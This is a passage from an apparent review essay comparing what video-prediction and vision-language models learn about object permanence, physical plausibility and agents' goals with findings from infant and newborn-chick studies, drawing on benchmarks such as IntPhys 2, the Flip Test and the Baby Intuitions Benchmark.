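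The failure on solidity matters most for the comparison with infants, because solidity is one of Spelke's four principles and the swinging-screen experiment depends on it. V-JEPA appears to have learned that objects continue to exist, but not that they can't pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model sees only three or four seconds at a time, at a low frame rate, and collisions may be rare in its training videos. A learner may also have to push things around to find out how they interact. If rarity is the cause, the failure is consistent with compression, since a regularity that seldom matters saves few bits.

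V-JEPA's order of learning may differ from an infant's too. On GRASP, training raised its score by 10 points on continuity and nearly 8 on inertia, whereas infants seem to expect continuous paths well before smooth ones. One might expect this of a learner that absorbs whatever regularities are in its data, but the infant and model tests aren't matched closely enough to put much weight on the difference.

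### What 128 hours of video means

The result that drew the most attention was V-JEPA's score of above 70% on every IntPhys concept after training on only 128 hours of unique video. But Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of footage, so the model went over those 128 hours about 2,000 times. A baby sees each hour once and may replay some of it in sleep, but not thousands of times. The experiment shows that 128 hours of video contain enough information to learn about object permanence, but not whether a learner could extract it in one viewing.

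The kind of training video made a large difference, and instructional videos worked best. V-JEPA scored almost at chance when trained only on a collection of short clips of particular motions, such as throwing or uncovering something. The way the training hid parts of the video mattered less. Hiding small random pieces instead of a large block lowered the score on IntPhys by about 5 points, compared with an average of 20 points on ordinary video classification.

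Garrido and colleagues conclude that latent prediction, which means predicting in a learned summary space, is the key ingredient. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differed in their training data and in other details of the objective. There is still a good theoretical reason to expect latent prediction to do better on tests of this kind.

### Why pixel prediction can hide what a model knows

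Suppose a ball goes behind a box and is equally likely to come out at any of four places. A pixel's brightness is 1 where there is a ball and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty is the squared error. The best prediction is then 1/4 at each of the four places, which looks like a faint smear. The total error is (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 3/4 if the ball comes out at one of them, and 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 if it vanishes.

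So the impossible video gets the lower surprise score, even though the model has learned that the ball still exists and therefore predicted a smear instead of an empty background.

A latent predictor can avoid this problem. Its encoder might use one number for whether a ball is in view, 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and leave out the ball's exact position because the predictor can't predict it. The model can then confidently predict 1, so the error is 0 if the ball comes out and 1 if it doesn't. Real encodings are unlikely to be this simple, but the impossible video can still produce a larger error.

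The problem in the example is partly the scoring. The pixel model's predictions do include the ball, and a better way of reading them would reveal it. The example also suggests that pixel error should work well enough when there is little uncertainty to blur the predictions. This fits PLATO, which also used pixel error to score surprise, but on simple simulated scenes where the next frame was fairly predictable.

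A drawback of latent prediction is that the encoder keeps what is predictable, whether or not it matters to people. If the encoder drops a child at the far end of the street because five patches of jittery movement are hard to predict, no probe can recover the child from the summary. A pixel model still has to predict those five patches, even if only blurrily.

### Predicting a frame from a tenth of itself

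*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) keeps pixel prediction but removes most of the uncertainty. Its Zero-shot World Model trains on pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, each divided into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. The model receives all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, about 102 patches chosen at random, and predicts the other 922.

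The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few patches from the second show where things have moved. If one of those patches contains part of a cup's rim, slightly to the left of where it was, the model can predict the rest of the second frame well by moving the whole cup left and leaving the table where it is. Without any patches, it would have to allow for all the ways the cup might have moved. Revealing 10% of the second frame's patches removes about 90% of the prediction error.

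This makes it possible to test what the trained model has learned about objects without a probe or labelled examples. The model is given a picture of the cup on the table and an input indicating that one patch of the cup has shifted slightly. It then predicts the second frame. A short program compares this with the prediction for an unshifted patch and marks every pixel that moved with the patch. If the model has learned where the cup ends, the marked pixels will be the ones that make up the cup.

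Aw and colleagues call this approximate causal inference because it compares what happens with and without a minimal change. It is more demanding than a probe, since it works only if the model itself predicts that the cup will move as one thing. A rule that neighbouring patches move alike wouldn't be enough, because a model using it would predict that the table next to the cup moves too.

The same approach gives other quantities, some of which build on others. The program measures motion by tracing where each point in one frame appears in the next. It gets depth by tracing points in the same way between the views of a left and a right camera, since near things shift more than far ones.

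### Training on one child's view

Aw and colleagues trained a version of the model on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 children, aged about five months to five years. Such footage is shaky, blurred and repetitive, and earlier methods had learned much less from it than from curated collections.

The model found objects about as well as several systems trained on a large set of human-labelled images, though slightly less well than SAM2, which learned from far more human labelling. It correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. In a new test of physical understanding, it predicted what would happen when a hand moved, lifted or pushed one or two objects, and scored close to 100% in most categories. A newer version of V-JEPA did about as well when trained on its usual data, but not when trained on the children's videos.

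The scoring on that last test was generous. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was, so moving the right object in roughly the right direction was usually enough. The model also received the hand's new position.

A stricter test of efficiency used 132 hours of video from a single child between 9 and 30 months old. Performance hardly changed on most tasks, even when the model went through the videos just once, in the order the child had lived them, with some shuffling within each day. That is much closer to a baby's situation than V-JEPA's 2,000 passes. However, the child chose where to look. A nine-month-old already follows moving things and turns to look at whatever a hand is holding, so someone with a concept of objects was pointing the camera.

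The model was slow to learn object boundaries. It reached 80% of its eventual improvement on depth after about 5% of its training, on the physics test after 9%, and on finding objects after 70%. Aw and colleagues warn that these differences partly reflect how hard each test was, and that nobody yet has matched tests for children.

### The objective and the readout

To find out where the success came from, Aw and colleagues tested two training objectives, each with two ways of reading out answers. The alternative objective hid 45% of each frame, so the model saw the same total amount of picture as with the original objective, but spread evenly across both frames. The alternative readout matched patches with similar internal activity instead of nudging. The original objective combined with nudging gave the best results on motion, depth and finding objects, and changing either one made them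 worse.

The two objectives produced internal activity that looked about equally good when the researchers matched patches by similarity. But nudging worked far worse on the model that had seen half of each frame. With half the second frame in view, no single patch carries much information about motion, so shifting one patch barely changes the prediction. Two models can therefore represent the same items in similar ways and still differ in whether those representations can be used to pick out an object.

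Aw and colleagues also acknowledge the model's limits. It works with two frames at a time, so it can't represent anything that stays hidden for longer, and they didn't test object permanence. It can find the edges of a cup but has no category "cup", or any other semantic concept. Because it makes a single best guess, its predictions blur when the future is uncertain, and the smeared ball returns when it predicts further ahead.

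PLATO was given the boundaries of objects and learned that objects persist. The Zero-shot World Model learned the boundaries but has no way to show whether it learned persistence. V-JEPA learned something about persistence from raw video, but its surprise score doesn't show which parts of the picture it groups together. Five-month-old infants apparently both find the boundaries of objects and expect objects to persist, and a model with the human category "object" would have to do the same.

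### Is the concept in the model or in the question?

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". On this view, a child starts with a small fixed scaffold (an architecture, a learning rule and some short readout programs) and learns all the content from experience. They suggest that evolution may have wired in the readout programs as circuits. These programs are short enough to fit in a genome, which couldn't hold a large store of facts about the world.

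This is close to the distinction between innate content and innate learning machinery, but the readout programs are hard to classify as either. The program for finding objects marks whatever moves along with the nudged patch, which is very nearly Spelke's principle of cohesion. The network learned which pixels move together, but a person wrote the rule that picks them out as an object.

Aw and colleagues reply that every readout contains an instruction of this kind, including the ones they used for rival models. That's fair, and it's also true of probes and surprise scores. But it means that "the model learned what an object is" can be true even if the model doesn't single out objects on its own. This might be good news for ontology identification, because if people can write a short program that finds objects in a predictor's behaviour without labelled examples, they have met a version of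 the few-examples test. But nobody has an equally short program for "person" or "property". For example, nudging a patch of someone's sleeve would pick out the person and the coat together.

### Raising networks like chicks

Comparing models with babies is difficult partly because their visual input is so different, but chicks allow a closer match. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes as a standard that a machine with a chick's learning mechanisms, body and surroundings should develop the same preferences and abilities.

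In an earlier experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks each spent their first week with one virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks saw that object from new angles on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. They tended to stay near the familiar object, even when its image from the new angle differed more from what they had seen in the first week than the unfamiliar object's image did.

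In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine. They recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick moving around in it, which is a little over two hours at ten images a second. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the images. A transformer starts without the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together.

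One transformer learned to give similar summaries to images less than a third of a second apart and different summaries to images further apart. Another learned by pixel prediction, filling in the hidden 90% of each clip. Both recognized the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did, though the first transformer did better than the second. So pixel prediction can support object recognition, even in a world with only one object.

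The comparison with chicks isn't quite fair, because the main scores came from a simple classifier trained on labelled images of both objects, often from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. A chick gets no labels and hadn't seen the second object before the test. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which scored above chance.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested convolutional networks, whose design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. Without training, a 10-layer network scored 60% and a 34-layer network scored 76%, since each layer adds more of this built-in structure. Training with the best learning method raised the 10-layer network to 89% but improved the 34-layer one by only 4 points. Built-in structure and learning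 could largely substitute for each other, so we can't tell from a good score which of them produced it.

### Can generic fitting explain core knowledge?

Indiana University's *Radical Empiricism*, the abstract of a talk by Wood, draws a sweeping conclusion from such experiments. Wood argues that a brain starts from scratch and adapts blindly to whatever data reach it, before and after birth, much as species adapt by evolution. In this view, core knowledge is one product of that adaptation, and scientists don't need to postulate inborn systems for objects or number to explain why it appears so early. The abstract lists object recognition, imprinting and social preferences among the abilities that transformers developed in conditions like those of newborn animals, but it doesn't list object permanence.

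In another study by Wood and colleagues, chicks kept expecting an object behind the screen where it had gone, even after seeing it come back from behind the other screen thousands of times. Wood and colleagues say that an inductive bias lets a learner go beyond its data and also prevents it from learning certain patterns. The chicks showed both effects. The transformers showed the first when they recognized an object from a new angle. The second is a problem for a theory of generic fitting, since a good predictor would have learned that the object came back from behind the other screen.

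Fitting could still be the full explanation if the important fitting happened in the egg and then stopped. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested the first half of this idea by training transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of the activity waves that cross a chick's retina before it hatches. The early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines. The later layers drew on larger areas of the image, as they do in newborn brains, and began to group pictures of objects by shape, whereas untrained networks grouped them by colour. None of this happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

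This is good evidence that a general learner can develop some of the structure of a newborn's visual system from retinal waves. The shift from colour to shape may be less impressive than it sounds, since waves have outlines but no colours. The result is not yet evidence about hidden objects. The experiment still to be done is to train a network on waves, stop or slow its learning as a critical period might, put it in the unnatural chamber and see which screen it favours. If it still favoured the natural one, Wood's account would explain the hardest result without an inborn concept of an object.

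A simpler possibility is also that the chicks learn slowly from a strong starting bias. Such a learner could look rigid in its first week and flexible in its second month. *woods new preprint on object permanence*, an online commentary on the chick study, raises the question of whether thousands of examples over four days is a lot or a little. An ideal reasoner would need only a handful, but networks that learn by small adjustments often need to go over their data many times.

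People are more flexible than the chicks, at least when they answer questions. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and four- to six-year-olds watched on-screen events that broke the rules of solidity, continuity or contact. A small amount of exposure was enough for them to set a principle aside when predicting new events. They may have decided that anything can happen on a screen, and their considered predictions may have little to do with the system that sends a chick to one side of its chamber. But a video model would need to match the people's behaviour. It should learn that objects jump about when a film cuts from one shot to the next, and still expect a real cup to be where somebody left it.

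## When a video model passes an infant test, what has it learned?

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, so the test could do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. Researchers have since made harder videos and started checking whether a correct answer depends on the object that behaved impossibly.

### A harder version of the test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 realistic videos made with a video-game engine, many of them with a moving camera. Objects go out of sight when something blocks them or the camera turns away. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick obstacle in the way, and the ball either hits it and changes course or rolls straight through it. The other two have no obstacle, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course for no reason.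 Each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model's score doesn't improve just because one movement is harder for it to predict.

People first watched ten videos of possible events to get used to the style, then rated how plausible other videos were. The majority verdict of three people was right 96% of the time. Models did far worse, including some that had done well on the older test.

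| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 54% |
| People | not reported | 96% |

These figures overstate the models' typical performance, because Bordes and colleagues took each model's best result from about a dozen runs. On a held-out set of 344 videos, whose answers Meta keeps private, V-JEPA 2 scored 56% and people 92%.

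The drop could be due to V-JEPA's memory being too short rather than to a lack of any expectation that objects persist. Objects stay hidden for longer than in the older test, and a moving camera changes nearly every pixel.

Alternatively, the models may have trained on the wrong kind of video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of footage from three young children's head cameras scored 50% on IntPhys 2. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scored 53% after training on the same footage. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 3,000 times as much video, scored 52%. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%.

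All four scored so close to chance that the comparison can't show which kind of video is best. It does show that neither video from a child's view nor a huge amount of internet video was enough for these models. According to the paper, 472 hours is a small part of what a child sees, and the footage leaves out the child's own actions. The Zero-shot World Model learned object boundaries from similar footage, so the footage does contain usable information about them.

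Surprise scores might also miss something that the models represent, so other researchers have trained probes on the models' internal activity. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used simple probes to tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos. The probes were right 58% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49% with a VideoMAE model. Similar probes on V-JEPA 2 identified which of four visual styles a video had 98% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe scores of roughly 55% to 68% for other encoders and for diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. The models' activity therefore contains information about physical possibility to some extent, but simple probes recover much less of it than people get from watching the videos.

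### Surprise in the wrong part of the picture

A surprise score is normally an average over the whole picture and many frames. If a ball vanishes behind a box, the patches where it should have reappeared may be a small part of that average. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) therefore marked where and when the violation makes the possible and impossible videos in each pair differ. They computed V-JEPA's extra error on the impossible video both over the whole video and over the marked patches alone.

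In one pair, the impossible video had slightly more error overall, by 0.0007, so the usual method would count the answer as right. But at the violation, the impossible video had less error, by 0.032. Suppose the marked patches make up 5% of the total. The other 95% must then have had about 0.0024 more error each, since 0.95 × 0.0024 − 0.05 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0007. This difference was about 13 times smaller than the one at the violation, but it outweighed it in the average because it was spread over 19 times as many patches.

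V-JEPA's summaries of those other patches can differ between the two videos even if the patches look the same. The encoder bases each summary partly on the rest of the clip, so a missing ball can slightly change the summary of the wallpaper.

The usual method can also make the opposite mistake and count a correct response as wrong. In another pair, the model's error at the violation was clearly higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, by 0.069, but its error over the whole picture was lower. Xu and Cai compared the two measures on 150 pairs, using a small V-JEPA model trained on children's head-camera video.

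| | Right at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong overall | 24 | 60 |

Of the 66 answers that were right overall, 19 came from the wrong place. However, this was an early version of the model, saved after 10,000 of 83,250 training steps, and it did worse than guessing, which would have got 75 pairs right. The table shows that the usual score can mislead, but not how often it misleads for a model that does well.

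Some of the higher scores also changed when Xu and Cai looked only at the violation. A V-JEPA model trained on the three children's footage scored about 80% on continuity overall but only 54% at the violation, so most of its apparent success came from something other than the violation. The original large V-JEPA model's score rose from about 68% to 73%.

Agreement between the two measures isn't by itself a sign of understanding. For the small model, the agreement rate was about 89% of pairs before training, fell to 59% during training and returned to about 89% at the end, when the model was still performing near chance.

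### Movement or physics?

Even when prediction error appears in the right place, something other than an impossible event can cause it. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models that Xu and Cai tested had more error at the marked spot for the possible video than for the impossible one. They suggest that only the possible video had a moving object there, and that movement is harder to predict than its absence.

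Hristov and colleagues tested this kind of explanation directly. In their computer-generated scenes, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. The ball should stop on the platform and fall through the gap, and the other two outcomes are physically impossible. V-JEPA 2 had more error on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform beneath it.

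A test that used only gaps would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 predicts unsupported things will fall. With a single cut-off for labelling clips impossible, the model was right 81% of the time over gaps and 27% of the time over platforms. The cut-off wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible.

Changes that break no physical law can also affect a model's prediction error. *LeWorldModel (2026)* reports that a newer latent predictor had consistently higher prediction error when objects teleported. Hristov and colleagues found that giving this model the wrong action raised its error, as it should, but that a change of colour raised it too.

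*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in video generators. It compared how well 13 diffusion models handled 1,232 real videos played forwards and backwards. A backwards clip of a hammer breaking a vase reverses time and also puts the effect before its cause, while a backwards clip of a car on a motorway only reverses time. Several models, including LTX-Video, detected reversed video well but scored poorly on how much better they detected it in clips with an obvious cause than in clips without one.

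None of this fully explains V-JEPA's 98% score on the older IntPhys, which also showed each movement once in a possible video and once in an impossible one. A preference for one kind of movement would therefore not have helped. V-JEPA must have learned something about how the earlier part of a video constrains the later part, at least in simple scenes.

### What remains of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2's predictions with pairs of simple animations in which a ball rolls along a row and then either continues or vanishes. From the moment the two versions differed, they removed the row from the model's input, so the predictor had to predict it from the rest of the input. They checked whether the prediction was closer to the real summary of the row with the ball or without it.

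At first, the highest-scoring version examined in detail predicted the ball in 92% of 60 scenes, but about a quarter of a second later it predicted the ball in none of them. When the ball had come to rest before it disappeared, the model still predicted it in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last view would have kept the ball in nearly all of them.

The result depends partly on how much of the picture remains visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, as V-JEPA 2's training did, the same version kept favouring the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, though two other versions did not. Even after the model stopped favouring the ball, its predictions still contained weak information about it. So the model keeps some information about the ball, but too little reaches the prediction to determine its content.

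A test with a closed box made it clearer that the model can encode information without using it to predict. For the full three and a half seconds after the box closed, probes of the encoder's activity could tell at least 91% of the time whether the box contained a ball. The same kind of probe, applied to the predictor's output for the same part of the picture, found a ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. This resembles the dashboard model that encodes "person" but forecasts an empty street.

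### A few millimetres from falling

Infant tests show a finished event and measure surprise. Another way to test a model is to show it the beginning and see what it predicts. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video generators the first frame of a scene and a neutral description of two possible outcomes, such as a box staying on a table or tipping off. Each scene had a nearly identical partner in which a small change made the other outcome correct, such as the box sitting slightly further over the edge.

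A model solves a pair of scenes only if its videos for both show the right outcome. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs (1/2 × 1/2), and giving the same answer to both scenes would solve none. Half of the 300 pairs were simulated, and half were based on photographs, staged footage or realistic edited images. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, for an average of 18.3%.

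The models scored below chance mainly because they tended to show the same outcome for both scenes in a pair. Among pairs with clear videos, they did this 72% of the time on realistic scenes and 89% on simulated ones.

When the models showed opposite outcomes for a pair of realistic scenes, they usually matched each outcome to the right scene. Across all 11 models, 307 realistic pairs were solved, and only 55 had outcomes that were swapped or otherwise both wrong. For simulated pairs, the counts were 60 and 42, not far from guessing. The models can apparently use familiar visual cues, such as a ring that is clearly wider than its post, but have trouble when only a position differs.

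A model could also pass a pair by reacting to any small change, so Luo and colleagues added controls. In the box scene, for example, the box's centre of mass might be 6 cm inside the edge, then 2 cm inside, 2 cm past and 6 cm past. Each step is 4 cm, but only the middle one should change the outcome, so the outer two are controls. Every video model changed its answer about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same frames, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the boundary and 15% of the controls.

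The strictest test used 30 object positions, spaced most closely around the tipping point. The three video generators were at most 6 percentage points more likely to show the event, such as a fall, on the side where it should happen than on the other side. For a newer vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon, the difference was 62 points, but it tended to predict the event too early, and only 38% of its answers right beside the tipping point were correct.

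### Drawing the future and working it out

A video generator has to predict what will happen and then draw it. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7% of pairs, up from 18.3%, and every other model also improved. Gemini could usually draw a box falling when told to, but it usually couldn't tell from the picture alone that the box would fall.

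The 73.7% result also shows that bad judging can't account for the score of 18.3%. Two Gemini models judged what each video showed, and one of them agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample. *PhyGround* (2026) reports a related weakness. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a collision between steel balls as almost completely unphysical when people found it realistic. But Luo and colleagues asked their judges only what happened, not whether it was realistic, and a judge recognized the right outcomes in nearly three-quarters of pairs once the model drew them.

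The pictures also contained enough information to solve the task. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs from the images alone and 93.3% when it could write code to measure them. With measurement, it also got more than 99% of the 480 frames in the strictest test right. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 answers, so the physics was easy once the model had located the objects.

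This is therefore a failure of today's video generators, not of AI in general. It doesn't necessarily apply to latent predictors such as V-JEPA, which don't produce videos and which Luo and colleagues didn't test. Gemini's success isn't evidence that prediction alone is enough, since general models like it also learn from text, instructions and feedback.

Compression may partly explain the generators' trouble. Few ordinary videos begin with an object balanced near its tipping point, and in many that do, a hand or an early wobble soon shows whether it will fall. A generator can therefore predict most training videos well without measuring an overhang. If so, these videos, like those of the marble with no barrier in its path, rarely penalize the simpler rule, which here ignores the overhang.

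Vision-language models have had the reverse problem, relying on what usually happens instead of what the video shows. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which a ball rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them. GPT-4o reported that the dominoes fell. VideoLLaMA3 made similar mistakes about the video but could find the gap between ball and dominoes when asked about a single frame, which shows that a model can have the relevant information and still answer from expectation. On 168 pairs of expected and unexpected events, GPT-4o judged both videos correctly 31% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%. Both models are much older than Gemini 4 Argon, and the tests differ, so the scores don't give a rate of progress.

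### Training on hidden objects

If ordinary video contains too few useful cases, engineers can make more. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that animate scenes from or inspired by infant research, such as balls entering tunnels, cups that change places and supports that slide away. Each program produced 10,000 training clips with different colours and lighting, giving a collection of 1.5 million clips called WROP. The researchers split each clip in half just before the important event and trained an existing video model, Cosmos3-Nano, to generate the second half from the first.

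Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which was which. The trained model came third, close behind two commercial systems that tied for first. It was by far the best of the four models that directly continue a video. In one scene, three cups stood on a turntable with a ball under the front cup. The trained model's video showed the correct cup being lifted after half a turn, while the video from the commercial model Seedance 2.5 showed the cup now at the front being lifted.

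The benefits were uneven. The model ranked first when a screen passed in front of stationary objects but eighth on collisions. Similarly, V-JEPA did better on hidden objects than on solidity.

It's hard to say how much difference the training made. The test used the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the trained model had been trained on every kind of scene in the test, while the models it was compared with had not. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test Cosmos3-Nano before the extra training. They acknowledge that differences in architecture could explain part of the gap between the models.

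Xie and Alanwar's before-and-after comparison is more informative about what training can do. They gave V-JEPA 2's predictor 3,000 further training steps on animations of objects in boxes. This raised how often it predicted the ball in the reopened box from 5% to 100%. It correctly left the ball out if the box had never held one, or if the ball had rolled away as the box closed. Learning to make this prediction evidently took little further training and no change to the encoder.

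The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84% to 93%, but training without any boxes also raised it. Xie and Alanwar conclude that, for these models, the benchmark doesn't track whether the predictor still represents the hidden ball. A developer who looked only at the IntPhys score could therefore mistake some other improvement for object permanence.

Training can also lead a model to predict something a person would not expect. Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on natural video, hiding parts of the picture from some moment onwards. It learned to keep hidden objects in its predictions for longer, but it mostly predicted that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible.

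Evidence on whether such lessons carry over to new tasks is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained two small open models on 660 of their video pairs, which raised their scores from 13% or 14% to 42% and 46%, and report gains on IntPhys 2 as well. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models trained on one physical task did not reliably improve on related ones, even when the tasks looked alike and depended on the same principles. Letting the models interact with the scene didn't help.

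### Which tests of sharing a category do these bear on?

The probes test what information can be read out of a model. They recover little about possible and impossible events from realistic scenes, but a great deal about what is inside a box from simple ones. Xie and Alanwar's work on the predictor tests whether the model uses such information, and their closed-box result is the clearest case here of information that can be read out but isn't used. Localized surprise is less direct evidence about use, because it shows whether predictions go wrong where the object should be, but not which internal activity caused the error.

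The ball over a platform or gap and the Flip Test concern the boundaries of events more than those of objects. A model might separate a box from a table exactly as people do and still misjudge whether the box will fall. People make similar mistakes when they stack dishes. So the Flip Test is good evidence that video generators don't track what determines an outcome, but weaker evidence that they lack the category "object".

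None of these studies tests whether people can show a model what they mean by "object" with a few examples. WROP used 10,000 clips for each kind of scene, but a handful might convey much of what a person would want to show with them.

### Would an infant pass?

The 96% score on IntPhys 2 came from people who could follow instructions and rate videos, not infants. Infant results are also usually group averages. A study can show that infants tend to look longer at an impossible event without showing that a particular infant would pick it out in nearly every pair, as a model must do to get a high score.

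Infants do well on some of the controls. The control in the swinging-screen experiment, which moved the box out of the screen's way, was a version of the platform and gap. The infants responded to that change, whereas V-JEPA 2 had higher error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform.

Xu and Cai cite work that measured infants' looks at particular parts of a scene and found a response that total looking time had hidden. They also cite work that tracked infants' pupil size from moment to moment. Infant studies that measure only total looking time can therefore miss the same things as an overall surprise score.

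Infants probably wouldn't solve the Flip Test's hardest pairs. In a 1992 study of support, Baillargeon, Amy Needham and Julie DeVos found that infants of six and a half months looked longer when a box stayed up with only 15% of its base on a platform than when it had 70%. Somewhat younger infants did not. In the Flip Test's easiest box pair, about 72% of the base is on the table in one frame and 28% in the other. In the hardest, the figures are 54% and 46%. The infants' comparison was a little easier than the easiest of these pairs, and they weren't asked to predict what would happen. But none of the 11 video models solved any of the box pairs, even the easiest.

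Newborn animals keep track of hidden objects much better than video models do. Wood's chicks could follow an object that a sliding screen had carried away, whereas V-JEPA 2, before its extra training, lost track of a ball inside a closed box within half a second.

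## Do predictive models learn what an agent is?

A model can predict a rolling ball from little more than its position and speed, but to predict someone crossing a room, it helps to know what they want and sometimes what they wrongly believe. No frame of video shows either, while text often states both outright, so a video model and a language model could end up with very different concepts of an agent.

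### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns infant experiments on goals into tests for machines. Each test uses silent animations of plain shapes moving around a grid, viewed from above. One shape is the agent, though it has no eyes or limbs. Eight short familiarization clips show how the agent behaves, and a ninth shows it doing something expected or unexpected.

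The preference task adapts Woodward's experiment with the hand and the two toys. In all eight clips, the agent goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new route to the object it has always chosen. In the unexpected ending, it takes its old route and arrives at the other object. A model that has learned only where the agent goes will give the expected ending a higher surprise score and so get the pair wrong.

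The benchmark also supplies 28,000 training episodes, which contain the elements of the tests but not in the same combinations. In some, the agent repeatedly picks one of two objects right beside it. In others, it travels across the grid to a single object. A model that combined what it learned from both would pass the preference task.

The first neural networks tested didn't learn what an agent is. One that predicted the next frame was right on 47.6% of pairs, and one that predicted the agent's next move was right on 48.3%, when guessing would give 50%. Both tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. A simpler network scored 26.3%, apparently because it had learned that the agent preferred a place. All three were very good at predicting that an agent would take the shortest path, but the first two predicted the shortest path almost as readily for an agent that had just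 made pointless detours in eight clips.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave the tests to 11-month-olds over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants per task. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object (p = 0.049) and when it took a needlessly long path (p = 0.008). A smaller group had already shown both effects. On the other four tasks, the infants showed no significant difference, so a perfect score on the benchmark is well beyond what anyone has shown infants can do. Some of those tasks may be poor measures of what infants know. In one, a new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. The three networks still didn't resemble the infants, and a hypothetical viewer that was never surprised would have matched the infants' results better than any of them.

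### Building in goals

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach. Its model assumes from the start that every agent has preferences among objects and some degree of efficiency, so it only has to infer what these are for each agent it observes.

Eight clips are enough for that. Suppose the model initially treats every strength of preference between two objects as equally likely. After the agent has chosen the same object eight times, the probability that it will do so again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. For efficiency, the model uses the rule

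π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that an agent in situation s takes action a, Q(s, a) is minus the cost of reaching the goal by starting with that action, and β is the agent's efficiency. If one step leads to a route that costs 2 units more than another, the agent is e^(−2β) times as likely to take it. That is about 14% as likely when β is 1, and equally likely when β is 0. An agent that keeps making detours lowers the model's estimate of β, so the model stops predicting short cuts for that agent.

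The model scored 99.7% on the preference task and at least 94.9% on every other task. However, it received the positions of the agent and objects instead of images, and its designers built in further rules, for example that an agent will settle for another object if its favourite is out of reach. Like ADEPT's physics engine, it shows which assumptions are sufficient but not whether a predictor would learn them. It also cannot represent false beliefs, because it assumes that agents always know what is within reach.

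### Better predictors and a false belief

Later networks did better without built-in goals. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (2022), Hein and Diepold's video transformer matched the infants more closely, but its errors showed that it exploited shortcuts. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024), Li, Yasuda and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next frame, and it scored 73.7% on the preference task.

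That is a real improvement, but the same model made odd predictions in other tasks. In one, an agent has to carry a key to a lock to remove a barrier. The model predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock, probably because it had learned how many frames barriers usually last rather than what removes them. When the trip to the key was longer than in training, the model got only 21.4% of pairs right.

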